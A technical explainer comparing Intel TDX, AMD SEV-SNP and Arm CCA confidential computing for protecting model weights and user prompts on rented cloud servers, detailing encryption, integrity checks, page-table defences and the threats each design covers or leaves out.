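# Confidential computing for AI workloads: Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA compared

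## What confidential computing protects, and from whom

Confidential computing protects data while a processor works on it. Encryption already protects data on disk and in transit over a network, but a program must decrypt its inputs before it can compute on them, which leaves them readable in memory. On a rented cloud server, the company that runs the machine can read them there, and so can anyone who breaks into that company's systems. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by running the customer's program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the processor hardware isolates from everything else on the server. The customer can check remotely that the TEE is genuine through attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which machine and software are running. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP)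 and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) each isolate an entire virtual machine.

### One request on a rented server

Suppose a developer has trained a language model and keeps its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, secret. A hospital wants to use the model to summarise patient records. The developer runs the model on a GPU server rented from a cloud provider, and the hospital sends its prompts there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's white paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) starts from the same three parties. The developer and the hospital each want to keep their own data secret without trusting anyone else. The provider wants to host the service and be able to show that it cannot see the weights or the records.

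In practice, the weights, the prompt and the answer have to exist as plaintext somewhere on the server. Running a model on an input (inference) means multiplying large matrices of weights with numbers derived from the prompt, and the processor needs the actual values to do it. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted data, but it is too slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts its overhead at up to 10,000 times, with minutes of computation for a simple image classifier. The table follows the weights, the prompt and the answer through one request on an ordinary cloud machine without confidential computing.

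| Moment | What lies in plaintext, and where | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The service starts | The disk key and all the weights, in main memory | The host's management software and any administrator with full rights on it |
| The weights move to the GPU | The weights, on the link from processor to GPU and then in GPU memory | Host software that controls the GPU; a person with a probe on the link |
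| The prompt arrives over an encrypted connection | The connection's keys and the prompt, in main memory | The same host software and administrators |
| The model computes | Prompt, weights and key-value cache (stored intermediate results for the conversation so far), in GPU memory | Host software that controls the GPU |
| The answer goes back | The output, in GPU memory and then main memory, until the server encrypts it for the network | All of the above |

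Prompts and model weights are exposed in memory for very different lengths of time. A prompt is there for seconds, so a thief who wants the hospital's records has to keep watching. The weights stay there for as long as the service runs, so a single copy of memory captures them all. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), an overview of how companies host language models, lists rogue administrators among those who could make such a copy. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) adds other customers on the same machine and people with physical access to the hardware. Encrypting the disk does not help much, because the decryption key is in memory too.

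### How a hypervisor runs a guest

The provider can access customers' memory because of the way virtual machines work. One physical server usually runs several customers' virtual machines. Each one, called a guest, has its own operating system, which behaves as if it had a computer to itself. The hypervisor, part of the provider's software on the server (the host), creates the guests, divides processor time and memory among them, and provides them with virtual devices such as disks and network cards.

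The guest's instructions usually run directly on the processor. When an event occurs that the guest cannot handle alone, such as a disk access or a device interrupt, the processor stops the guest and hands control to the hypervisor, which handles the event and resumes the guest. The handover exposes the registers, the storage slots inside the processor that hold the values in use, which might include part of an encryption key or a few words of a patient's record. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the processor writes the registers to a save area in memory so that the guest can resume where it stopped. In ordinary virtualization, the hypervisor can read and change that save area freely.

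Memory addresses pass through two translations. A program in the guest uses its own private addresses, and the guest's operating system keeps a page table that maps each 4-kilobyte page of them to what the guest treats as physical memory. A second table, controlled by the hypervisor, maps those pages to real locations in the memory chips. Suppose the hospital's prompt is in the guest's page 5, which the hypervisor's table maps to page 912 of the server. If the hypervisor changes that entry to 1340, the guest's next read of page 5 returns whatever is in page 1340, even though the guest's own table hasn't changed. Encryption alone therefore doesn't fully protect the guest's memory, because the hypervisor still needs some control over the second table to allocate memory.

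### Encrypting memory

TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt a guest's memory in the processor's memory controller, as data leaves for the memory chips. Inside the processor package, data stays in plaintext, and the hardware relies on access checks to keep other software away from it. Each guest has its own key, which the hypervisor has no access to.

The cipher is AES in a mode called XTS (older AMD server chips use a close relative, XEX). It works on blocks of 16 bytes and mixes in a value, the tweak, that depends on where the block lies:

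C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here P is the plaintext block, C the ciphertext, E encryption under the guest's key, T the tweak, and ⊕ the bit-by-bit combination of two blocks (XOR). Intel's chips compute the tweak by encrypting the block's physical address with a second key (Intel, 2026). Two copies of the same record at different addresses therefore look unrelated when encrypted, and an encrypted block that the host copies to another address decrypts to noise.

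Nothing in the formula changes over time, though, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, a property known as deterministic encryption. AMD (2022) illustrates the risk in guidance for programmers. An attacker who knows that the guest has just stored a 0 at some location notes the ciphertext there, and can infer that the guest has stored 0 again whenever that ciphertext reappears at the same location. In the hospital's case, the block might hold a test result. Intel describes the attack as building a dictionary for each 16-byte block, and warns that its encryption keeps data confidential against physical attackers only if they see the ciphertext just once.

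Guest software can keep repeated values from producing the same ciphertext by adding a counter or a fresh random value on every write, which uses extra memory. Recent Intel and AMD processors can also keep host software from seeing the ciphertext, so an attacker would have to tap the memory bus. Even without these defenses, the attack reveals little about the weights, because the guest writes them once and leaves them in place. A cryptographic key is a better target, because code that uses one may rewrite the same few blocks in a pattern that depends on the key's bits. That key may be the one that unlocks the weights.

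### Integrity and freshness

An attacker who cannot read memory may still be able to change it. Suppose the serving software keeps a list of the clinicians who may see patient summaries, and the entry for one doctor is "allowed". A malicious hypervisor copies the ciphertext of that entry. The hospital later withdraws the doctor's access, and the guest overwrites the entry with "denied". The hypervisor then puts the old ciphertext back, without having decrypted anything. Because the key and address are the same, the entry decrypts to "allowed" and the doctor regains access.

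In a replay attack, the hypervisor replaces an entry in guest memory with an older copy. Memory integrity means that the host cannot change or swap guest memory unnoticed, while freshness means that a read returns the latest value written. A common way to detect tampering is to store a short keyed checksum, called a message authentication code, beside each piece of data. The checksum would catch a hypervisor that wrote random bytes over the entry, but not one that restored an old entry together with its old checksum, because the guest did write both.

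AMD (2020), in the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, combines the two guarantees into one rule: if a guest can read a private page, it must see the value it last wrote there, and otherwise the processor raises an error. The rule also prevents the swap of pages 912 and 1340, and a related attack in which the hypervisor maps two guest pages to the same memory so that a write to one corrupts the other. AMD notes that none of these attacks discloses anything by itself. The guest's software has to act on the wrong value, as in the example of the list of clinicians, and it is hard to predict how software will behave once its memory is wrong.

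How well memory is protected depends on how the attacker reaches it. Against software attacks, Intel claims confidentiality, integrity and protection from replay, with or without memory checksums. Against physical attacks, it claims partial confidentiality, partial integrity if the checksums are on, and no protection from replay in either case. The processor can check each memory access by host software, but someone who rewrites the memory chips directly bypasses those checks.

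The industry developed these protections in stages. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the best-known earlier design, protected an enclave, a walled-off part of a single program. Developers had to split their programs into trusted and untrusted halves, programs with heavy input and output ran slowly, and SGX did not support GPUs. *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) attributes the weak uptake of enclaves among cloud customers largely to the rewriting they required. In 2016 AMD instead encrypted the memory of whole virtual machines, so that existing software could run without changes. It added encryption of the registers in 2017 and brought the integrity rule to market in 2021 as SEV-SNP, with its third generation of EPYC server chips. Intel followed with TDX, which it opened to the public with its fifth-generation Xeon processors, and Arm built CCA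 into version 9 of its architecture. A virtual machine protected in this way is called a confidential VM.

### The attackers, from weakest to strongest

The mildest threat is another customer whose virtual machine shares the server. In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI considers ordinary virtualization adequate for keeping tenants apart. It still recommends confidential VMs as a second layer, because a tenant who breaks out of a virtual machine may gain an administrator's powers. Asad and colleagues point out that on a host with SEV-SNP, even that tenant would find the other customer's memory encrypted.

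The vendors built confidential VMs mainly to protect guests from a compromised hypervisor, controlled by an intruder or a dishonest administrator. The attacker can read and write any region of host memory, edit the second-level page table, pause and copy the guest, inject interrupts and control every device the guest uses. Confidential computing has to make most of these powers useless. Vendors leave the guest's programmers to defend against many side channels, which leak information through timing or memory access patterns.

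How well the protection works is disputed. ANSSI calls confidential computing the only hardware-based protection on the market against a malicious administrator, but concludes that it is not secure enough against one who mounts targeted, active attacks. The agency bases this judgment on a decade of published breaks. It also notes that no Common Criteria profile, the standard basis for certifying security products, exists yet for this kind of remote execution.

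An operator may also control the firmware, the low-level code that starts the machine and keeps running beneath the operating system. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) assumes an adversary who controls the boot firmware as well as the hypervisor, and who can give the guest false descriptions of its hardware, a false clock and poor random numbers. Firmware also configures the memory, and a dishonest configuration could make a protected address and an unprotected one refer to the same cells. Intel's design checks for such overlaps and locks the settings before TDX starts. In many cloud offerings, according to ANSSI, the provider also supplies the first code that a confidential VM runs, so the hospital and the developer may end up trusting software from the party they meant to exclude.

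*A person with physical access.* Encryption protects against a thief who removes memory modules and reads them elsewhere, but it may not stop attacks on the memory bus of a running machine. After researchers demonstrated such an attack on current server memory, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix because AMD considers physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP. Asad and colleagues point out that the company running the hypervisor usually owns the building too, so the customer has to trust it with physical access to the machine while distrusting it as the hypervisor's operator.

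Of the exclusions, physical attacks may matter most to the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that the research institute RAND recommends confidential computing for models whose theft would be dangerous, provided the TEE protects against physical attacks. AMD excludes live attacks on the memory bus, and Intel protects against physical attacks only partially.

All three designs ultimately depend on the chip's manufacturer, whose keys are used to certify every machine. Users have to trust the manufacturer to be honest and to be able to resist a government that wants those keys.

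### What no design covers

The provider can switch the machine off, and it decides when a guest runs and how much memory the guest gets. Misono and colleagues note that a malicious hypervisor may never schedule a confidential VM. If the hospital needs the service at all hours, it must rely on a contract or a second provider for availability.

Confidential computing does not protect against bugs in the guest. A confidential VM contains a full operating system, typically millions of lines of code, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it can break in with a crafted request. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also lists as threats vulnerable inference code, applications that log what users send, and a malicious guest image from the model's provider. In the running example, the developer writes the guest's software, so the hardware hides the hospital's prompts from the cloud provider but not from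 the developer's code. Attestation identifies that code, but someone still has to read it and judge whether it leaks the prompts. Without that review, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe, the hospital has to trust the developer.

Isolation also does not stop anyone from copying a model by using it. A customer can send a large number of prompts, collect the answers and train another model to imitate them. The processor handles these requests as legitimate traffic, and the answers leave the TEE because the service is meant to return them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list defences against extracting a deployed model among the requirements for keeping it confidential, but the developer has to build them into the service, for example by limiting how much each account can query the model. Queries can also leak training data. Chrapek and colleagues warn that public queries to a model trained on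 health records could reconstruct names, Social Security numbers and full medical histories.

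## How Intel TDX isolates a virtual machine

With TDX, the hypervisor still manages the server's processors and memory, but the TDX module, a separate program that Intel writes and signs, carries out every operation that touches a protected guest, which Intel calls a trust domain. The hypervisor asks the module to create the guest, give it memory or run it, and the module rejects requests that would break the isolation. The module's base specification (Intel, 2025) is the fullest account of the design.

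### A processor mode for the module

Intel processors already have one mode for hypervisors and another for guests. TDX adds Secure Arbitration Mode (SEAM), which has the same two levels. The TDX module runs in SEAM root mode, and trust domains run in SEAM non-root mode. Ordinary virtual machines continue to run on the same server under the hypervisor alone. The hypervisor calls the module with the SEAMCALL instruction, and a trust domain calls it with TDCALL. Each caller selects a function by putting its number in a register. For example, SEAMCALL function 0 runs a trust domain's virtual processor, and TDCALL function 4 produces a report on the guest.

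The provider's software loads the TDX module, so the processor has to verify it. At boot, the server's firmware reserves a range of memory for SEAM, and a step called MCHECK verifies the memory and processor configuration. The firmware or operating system then launches a small loader, which the processor verifies and runs from on-chip memory. This loader installs a second, persistent loader in the SEAM range. The persistent loader checks Intel's signature on the TDX module and installs the module. The hypervisor then proposes which memory regions trust domains may use, and the module compares them with the list that MCHECK approved.

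### Building a trust domain

The hypervisor builds a trust domain through a series of SEAMCALLs.

1. It picks a free key number and a page of memory for the domain's main control structure. The module creates the domain, and the processor loads an encryption key for that number into its memory controllers.
2. It hands over more pages for control structures, along with configuration settings, which may come from a manifest supplied by the customer.
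3. It creates the virtual processors.
4. It asks the module to copy in the boot image, usually virtual firmware and some empty memory. The module encrypts each page under the domain's key and adds the page's guest address to the measurement, a running SHA-384 hash. The hypervisor then has the module hash the contents 256 bytes at a time, which takes 16 calls for a 4-kilobyte page.
5. It finalizes the measurement. The module allows no further changes to it, and the domain can start.

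These steps do not stop a dishonest hypervisor from loading its own boot code, but that code would produce a different measurement, which the hospital or the developer can compare with the expected one before sending any data. Most of the guest's software loads after this point, and the guest can record it in separate runtime registers that the module also protects. If the hypervisor creates a domain in debug mode, the module lets the host read and change the domain's private memory. The domain's report includes the debug setting, so a relying party has to check for it.

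### Entering and leaving

To run the guest, the hypervisor calls the TDX module, which loads the saved registers of one virtual processor and switches to the guest. When an interrupt or a fault stops the guest, control passes to the module. It saves the guest's registers to an encrypted control structure, overwrites the processor's registers with synthetic values and then returns to the hypervisor. The hypervisor receives the reason the guest stopped, but not the values the guest was working on.

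A guest that needs a service from the hypervisor, such as a disk read, exits voluntarily through the TDCALL instruction and specifies which registers to expose. The TDX module handles some requests, such as one for a report on the guest, without involving the hypervisor, and then resumes the guest.

The hypervisor still decides when to interrupt the guest, so it can stop the guest after every instruction, known as single-stepping, and look for traces that each one leaves in the processor's caches. The module therefore treats an interrupt as a possible attack if the guest has completed no more than one instruction since it was last entered. Where the module cannot count instructions, it checks whether about 2 to 3 microseconds have passed or the guest has moved more than 32 bytes through its code. If it detects a possible attack, it lets the guest run a small random number of further instructions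 before passing on the interrupt. A related defence keeps the guest paused until missing pages are back, so that the hypervisor cannot make the same instruction fault repeatedly. Google notes in its review of TDX 1.5 that researchers have since found ways around the defences against single-stepping.

### Private and shared memory

One bit of a guest address marks the memory as private or shared. The guest sets this bit in its own page tables, and all of its memory starts out private. For shared addresses, the processor uses a second-level page table in host memory, which the hypervisor edits as it would for any virtual machine. For private addresses, it uses a separate table, the Secure EPT, which the TDX module manages and which stays encrypted under the domain's key.

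This arrangement prevents the page swap described earlier, because the hypervisor cannot edit the entry for the hospital's prompt. The hypervisor can request that the module move the page with its contents, or remove it and add a new one. The guest cannot use a new page until it accepts the page through a TDCALL, at which point the module fills the page with zeros. A guest that accepts each address only once would therefore detect the loss of its data instead of reading whatever the attacker had put there.

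Removing a page from a guest takes several steps because processors keep copies of recent address translations. The TDX module first blocks new translations for the page. The hypervisor then interrupts every processor running the guest, and each one discards its old translations when it re-enters the guest. The module releases the page only after this is done. Otherwise, the guest could keep writing confidential data to the page after the hypervisor had given it to someone else.

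The module also keeps a table of physical pages, the Physical Address Metadata Table (PAMT), which records whether each page is free and which trust domain owns it. This stops the hypervisor from giving one page to two domains. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, the table takes up roughly 1/256 of the server's memory, or 8 gigabytes on a server with 2 terabytes.

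Every memory access carries a key number in the upper bits of the physical address, which the memory controller uses to select the right guest's encryption key. The firmware reserves some of these numbers for TDX. According to Intel, the processor rejects addresses that use them outside SEAM, so the hypervisor cannot address memory through a trust domain's key. The module never assigns one number to two domains at once, and it makes the hypervisor flush old data from the caches before reusing a number. The reserved numbers limit how many trust domains can exist at a time. In the Linux documentation's sample boot log, the firmware reserves 48 numbers and the module needs one for its own data, which leaves room for 47 trust domains.

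### Logical and cryptographic integrity

TDX detects tampering with private memory in one of two modes.

In logical integrity mode, the memory controller stores one extra bit, the TD-owner bit, with each 64-byte line of memory. A write under a trust domain's key sets the bit to 1, and any other write clears it to 0. If the hypervisor overwrites a line of the model's weights, the bit becomes 0 and the guest's next read of that line raises an error. Because of the same bit, host software that reads a private line gets zeros instead of the ciphertext.

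Cryptographic integrity mode keeps the owner bit and adds a 28-bit authentication code. The memory controller uses a secret key to compute the code from the ciphertext, the owner bit and the address-dependent tweak used in encryption. It can therefore detect when someone alters the ciphertext in the memory chips or moves it to another address, which the owner bit alone would not reveal. A random change has about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing the check.

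Some newer platforms instead implement logical integrity with an Access Control Table, which holds one owner bit per 4-kilobyte page. Only the module changes the table. The memory controller checks it on both reads and writes and silently drops any host write to a private page.

| Action | Logical integrity, bit per line | Logical integrity, Access Control Table | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
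| Host software reads private memory | Gets zeros | Gets zeros | Gets zeros |
| Host software writes to private memory | Guest's next read fails | Write has no effect | Guest's next read fails |
| Someone alters ciphertext in the memory chips | Undetected; guest reads scrambled data | Undetected; guest reads scrambled data | Guest's next read fails |
| Someone restores an old line with its old code and owner bit | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected |

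In its 2021 white paper, Intel called cryptographic integrity the default, but the 2025 specification makes it a platform setting chosen by whoever configures the server. Intel offers this mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors and recommends it as additional protection against physical attacks that make two addresses point to the same memory. An operator may leave it off because its integrity codes take up space that the memory would otherwise use to correct errors.

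When the guest reads a damaged line, the module marks the trust domain as dead, and the hypervisor can only tear it down. Stopping the domain prevents an attacker from repeatedly guessing authentication codes, but it also lets a hostile host easily crash a guest, and a careless host can do so by accident. The Linux documentation warns that on the first few generations of TDX hardware, a host write smaller than a full line can silently corrupt private memory, and that the resulting error looks like a hardware fault.

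### What the guest must defend itself

The module protects private memory and registers, but the guest still has to communicate with the host. Network packets and disk blocks pass through shared buffers, which the hypervisor can read and change. TDX doesn't encrypt or authenticate this traffic, so the guest has to do both, for example with disk encryption and encrypted network connections. The Linux documentation advises kernel developers to trust shared memory no more than a user program's memory.

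Exceptions are another route for attack. A hypervisor normally reads the guest's registers to handle an access to a virtual device. In TDX, the guest instead receives a virtualization exception, and its kernel decodes the instruction and passes only the necessary values to the hypervisor. The guest's kernel therefore takes on work the hypervisor would otherwise do, and it has to treat every answer from the hypervisor as potentially hostile.

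The hypervisor also controls whether an access to shared memory raises such an exception, so it could trigger one when the kernel is least able to handle it. The module blocks further interrupts until the kernel reads the exception's details. If the kernel causes a second exception before then, the guest fails with an unrecoverable error, so the early part of the handler must not access shared memory. For private memory, Linux avoids the problem by accepting pages before it uses them, and the guest's firmware typically accepts the first 512 megabytes so that the kernel can start.

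### Versions 1.5 and 2.0

TDX 1.5 added live migration, which moves a running trust domain to another server. Each server runs a small helper, called a migration trust domain, and the two helpers agree on session keys. The TDX module on the first server exports the guest's memory and registers, encrypted with those keys, and the module on the second server imports them. The guest keeps running for most of the transfer. The customer has to trust the helper, because it handles the keys that protect the guest's state in transit. The module records a hash of the helper, which the customer can check.

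Partitioning, also new in 1.5, lets one trust domain contain up to four virtual machines. One acts as a hypervisor for the other three, which can run operating systems without TDX support. The provider's hypervisor remains outside the trust domain. A developer could use partitioning to separate the inference server from the code that handles keys, although the inner hypervisor then has to isolate the machines from one another. Version 1.5 also allows an operator to replace the module while trust domains continue to run. The old module passes its state to the new one, and the guest's later attestation reports show the new security version.

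Version 2.0 of the TDX module introduced TDX Connect, which lets a trust domain exchange data directly with an approved device such as a GPU. Without it, a guest has to encrypt weights and prompts before sending them to the GPU through shared memory. The processor limits which versions an operator can run. For example, according to the Linux documentation, the 1.5 series runs on Sapphire Rapids Xeons but not on the later Granite Rapids, which needs 2.0.

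### What customers must trust, and what Intel excludes

Cheng and colleagues list the trusted computing base (TCB) of TDX 1.0. It includes the processor with its virtualization and memory encryption features, the TDX module and the two loaders. It also includes SGX, the SGX enclaves that Intel provides for signing attestations, and the guest's own software. The hypervisor, the boot firmware, the devices and the provider's staff are outside the TCB.

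Intel publishes source code for the module and loaders, so customers can inspect it. They still need to know that the signed programs were built from that code, and Cheng and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this meant trusting Intel's build process. For the loaders, Intel also publishes build instructions, so outsiders can rebuild them and compare the result with the signed version.

Intel's security objectives do not cover denial of service or the physical replay of old memory contents. Cheng and colleagues also exclude fault injection, such as disturbing the power supply to cause errors, and attacks that infer secrets from the processor's timing or power use.

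Intel's position on other physical attacks is less clear. Kodalapura, who leads research into attacks on Intel's confidential computing products, lists protection against simple physical attacks, such as probing memory or swapping memory modules, among the objectives of TDX. But when researchers broke SGX by tampering with the memory bus, Intel said that its encryption was never meant to stop attackers with that kind of access, and that it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. TDX uses the same type of encryption, so it has the same limit.

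## How AMD SEV-SNP isolates a virtual machine

The hypervisor runs an SEV-SNP guest with VMRUN, the same instruction it uses for any other virtual machine, and there is no counterpart to the TDX module. The hypervisor also keeps the second-level page table (AMD's "nested page table") in its own memory and can edit it freely. The processor checks the translations from that table against a separate record of who owns each page, and it blocks any access that doesn't match. A second, much smaller processor on the same chip manages the encryption keys and sets up new guests.

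### Three generations

The first version, SEV (2016), encrypts the guest's memory but leaves the registers readable in the save area each time the guest stops. SEV-ES (Encrypted State) closed that gap in 2017 by having the processor encrypt the save area whenever the guest stops. The processor also protects the save area with a check value that exposes tampering (Wilke, 2025, *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*). When the hypervisor needs a register value, for example to emulate a disk, the guest's exception handler passes it through a shared page, much as on TDX.

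Under SEV-ES, the hypervisor could still write to the guest's memory, so the replay and page-swap attacks described earlier remained possible. AMD's 2020 white paper describes the hypervisor that SEV and SEV-ES guard against as "benign but vulnerable", meaning it may have bugs but isn't trying to attack its guests. SEV-SNP assumes a malicious hypervisor, possibly working with the server's firmware, its devices and other guests, and stops the hypervisor from writing to private memory.

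The number of keys limits how many protected guests one server can run. According to AMD, the first EPYC chips had 15 keys, the second generation had 509, and the 9004 series has 1,006. The 9004 series also moved from 128-bit to 256-bit AES.

### The Secure Processor and the encryption bit

The AMD Secure Processor is an Arm core on the same chip as the main processor cores, with its own internal memory. It runs only firmware that AMD has signed. The hypervisor sends it commands through mailbox registers.

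To create a guest, the hypervisor picks an unused address space identifier (ASID) and has the Secure Processor activate it. The Secure Processor generates an encryption key and ties it to that ASID. The hypervisor then supplies the guest's first pages, usually its boot firmware. The Secure Processor adds each page's contents, guest address and type to the measurement, so a relying party can detect a changed layout as well as changed code. Because these pages start out unencrypted, they should contain no secrets. A disk key, for example, has to arrive after attestation, which uses a report signed by the Secure Processor.

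The hypervisor specifies an ASID each time it runs a guest, so it could run the hospital's guest under another guest's ASID. AMD argued that the guest would crash at once, because its code would decrypt to nonsense under the wrong key. Wilke notes that researchers showed this was only partly true before SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP also records the ASID of every page that belongs to a guest.

The guest chooses which of its pages to encrypt with an encryption bit, or C-bit, in each page table entry. If the bit is 1, the page is private and the memory controller encrypts it with the guest's key. If it is 0, the page is shared with the host. As on TDX, the guest has to encrypt any traffic that passes through shared pages. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption*, the processor always treats the guest's code and page tables as private, regardless of the bit's value.

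### One write through the Reverse Map Table

The Reverse Map Table (RMP) has a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory that a guest might use, so it takes up about the same share of memory as Intel's equivalent table. An ordinary page table maps a guest page to a physical page. The RMP does the reverse, recording each physical page's owner and the guest address where the page belongs.

Suppose the serving software writes the hospital's prompt to guest page 5, which the hypervisor has placed in physical page 912.

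1. The guest's own page table translates the program's address to guest page 5, with the C-bit set.
2. The hypervisor's nested page table translates guest page 5 to physical page 912.
3. The processor reads the RMP entry for page 912. The entry must assign the page to this guest and give guest page 5 as its address, and the guest must already have accepted the page.
4. If everything matches, the processor stores the translation in its cache of recent addresses, and the write goes ahead. Later writes to the page can use the stored result.

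If the hypervisor writes to page 912, the processor looks up the same entry, finds that a guest owns the page and raises a page fault. The processor also checks writes from devices, so a network card can't overwrite the prompt. The attack on the list of clinicians fails because the hypervisor can no longer put the old "allowed" entry back.

The processor checks every write, but it checks reads only when a protected guest reads its own private memory. The hypervisor can therefore still read page 912, but it gets ciphertext, where a TDX host would get zeros. AMD's recent chips offer a feature that hides the ciphertext too. The checks on writes slow down the hypervisor and ordinary virtual machines. AMD (2026) has specified a way to skip them in any 1-gigabyte region that contains no protected guest memory.

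### Assigning and validating a page

The check depends on the RMP entries being correct, but the hypervisor has to be able to change them because it still decides which guest gets which memory. SEV-SNP therefore assigns a page in two steps. First, the hypervisor uses the RMPUPDATE instruction to assign page 912 to the guest as guest page 5. This clears a "validated" bit in the entry. The hypervisor can no longer write to the page, and the guest can't use it as private memory until it accepts the page with a second instruction, PVALIDATE, which sets the bit. Only the guest can do this, and only for its own memory.

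Suppose the hypervisor tries to replace page 912 with page 1340. It runs RMPUPDATE to assign page 1340 to the guest, also as guest page 5, and changes the nested page table to match. The validated bit for page 1340 is 0, so the guest's next access to page 5 raises an exception. The guest has already validated page 5, so it can conclude that the hypervisor is attacking it. The same thing happens if the hypervisor takes page 912 back, restores old ciphertext and assigns the page again, because RMPUPDATE always clears the bit.

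This defence depends on the guest never validating the same address twice. If the guest kernel mistakenly responds to the exception by validating page 1340, both physical pages will have valid entries for guest page 5, and the hypervisor can switch between them by editing its own table. If the guest wrote "allowed" to page 912 and then "denied" to page 1340, the hypervisor could switch back to page 912 and the doctor would regain access. A guest that made the same mistake on TDX would get a page of zeros. AMD's white paper suggests that the guest either validate all its memory at boot and refuse to validate any more, or keep track of what it has validated.

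Hypervisors sometimes move guest memory to disk to free up space, which would give them another chance to change it. SEV-SNP therefore has the Secure Processor encrypt each page and store an authentication tag and the page's guest address in memory that no other software can write to. When the page returns, the Secure Processor checks that the contents are unchanged and puts the page back at its old guest address.

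### How this differs from TDX

An AMD hypervisor changes the mapping of a private page itself, and the processor catches a bad change when the guest next uses the page. On TDX, the hypervisor has to call Intel's module to change the mapping, so AMD relies on less trusted software for this operation. Taking a page back is also simpler on AMD because the hardware discards old translations automatically when it needs to, whereas the TDX module requires several steps from the hypervisor.

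The hypervisor still controls the nested page table, which lets it find out which pages a guest uses and when. Wilke points out that the RMP doesn't check the access rights and status bits in that table, so a hypervisor can withdraw access to a page and wait for the guest to fault on it. TDX keeps these bits out of the hypervisor's reach but still lets it block a page temporarily, so TDX guests leak much the same information.

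SEV-SNP also stores no data alongside ordinary guest data to detect tampering, such as Intel's owner bit or authentication code. The RMP controls which software may write to an address, but if someone alters the ciphertext directly in the memory chips, the guest reads scrambled data and gets no warning.

### Privilege levels and the service module

Guests often depend on the hypervisor for security services. For example, the hypervisor usually emulates a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that records which software a computer has booted. A confidential VM can't trust the hypervisor, so SEV-SNP lets the guest run such services itself, in a part of its memory that its own operating system can't reach.

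SEV-SNP has four virtual machine privilege levels, numbered from 0, the most powerful, to 3. For each private page, the reverse map table (RMP) records whether each level may read the page, write to it or run code from it. When the guest validates a page, level 0 gets full access and the other levels get none. Level 0 can then grant rights to the levels below it. A write succeeds only if the guest's page table, the hypervisor's page table and the RMP all allow it.

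The software at level 0 is usually a Secure VM Service Module (SVSM). AMD's *Secure VM Service Module for SEV-SNP Guests* (2026) defines a standard interface for it. Only level 0 can run PVALIDATE, so an operating system at a lower level has to ask the module to validate pages. The module must also fill each new page with zeros. It can provide a virtual TPM, and AMD's 2026 revision adds emulation of the guest's interrupt controller.

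The operating system can only reach the module by asking the hypervisor to switch levels, and a hostile hypervisor might ignore the request or run the module without one. So before each call, the operating system sets a flag in a page that both it and the module can access. If the module starts and finds the flag clear, it does nothing. When the operating system resumes, it clears the flag and checks the old value. If the flag was still set, the module never handled the call.

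*Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes two such programs. COCONUT is an SVSM written in Rust that runs at level 0, with Linux at level 1. Microsoft uses its own version, called a paravisor, on Azure. The paravisor handles the SEV-SNP protocols so that customers can move existing Windows and Linux systems into confidential VMs with little effort.

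A module running at level 0 can read every page in the guest, including the prompts and any weights in main memory. A module supplied by the cloud provider therefore raises the same problem as boot code from the provider. AMD expects the module to be part of the measured boot image, so attestation can show which module is running.

### The threats AMD covers and leaves out

AMD's white paper lists the threats that each generation addresses, and the table condenses that list. Rust Digger's documentation page *Protections* also reproduces the list. "Optional" means the guest has to turn the feature on.

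| Threat | SEV | SEV-ES | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host or device reads guest memory | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Someone removes memory chips and reads them elsewhere | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Host reads the guest's registers | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Host replays, corrupts, aliases or remaps guest memory | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Host returns the Secure Processor to old, flawed firmware | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
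| Host injects interrupts at the wrong moment | Not covered | Not covered | Optional |
| Host lies about the processor's features | Not covered | Not covered | Optional |
| Host manipulates the processor's branch prediction | Not covered | Not covered | Optional |
| Host tampers with debug registers | Not covered | Not covered | Optional |
| Host tracks the guest through caches, page accesses or performance counters | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
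| Someone attacks the memory bus while the guest runs | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Host refuses to run the guest | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Optional features protect against a hostile hypervisor that breaks an operating system's assumptions about hardware. For example, a hypervisor might understate how much memory the guest needs to save its processor state, so the guest would set aside too little space and the processor would write past the end of it. With an optional check, the Secure Processor verifies the values the hypervisor reports. The guest can also restrict the hypervisor to a single "doorbell" signal for interrupts and decide when to handle the underlying event.

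AMD leaves out attacks that track the guest's behaviour partly because it thinks they usually reveal which program is running, and that the program is less sensitive than the data. Code that can leak secrets this way, such as cryptographic libraries, needs its own defences. AMD's newer chips can virtualize the performance counters, which addresses one item on the list. The white paper includes a disclaimer that it describes AMD's goals, which the finished products may not fully meet.

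### What customers must trust, and what the motherboard firmware controls

The trusted computing base of SEV-SNP consists of the processor hardware, its microcode, the Secure Processor's firmware and everything in the guest, including any service module. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) divides the Secure Processor's firmware into a bootloader, an operating system and the SEV-SNP program, plus one more component on the latest chips it covers. Each component has its own security version number. If the customer lets a migration agent, which is a separate protected guest, decide which servers the guest may move to, the trusted computing base also includes that agent.

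The motherboard's UEFI firmware is not on the list. It comes from the motherboard's manufacturer, and no part of the system, including the Secure Processor, verifies it. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde replaced one of the firmware's modules with their own code in *FABRICKED*, and the server still booted with SEV-SNP active.

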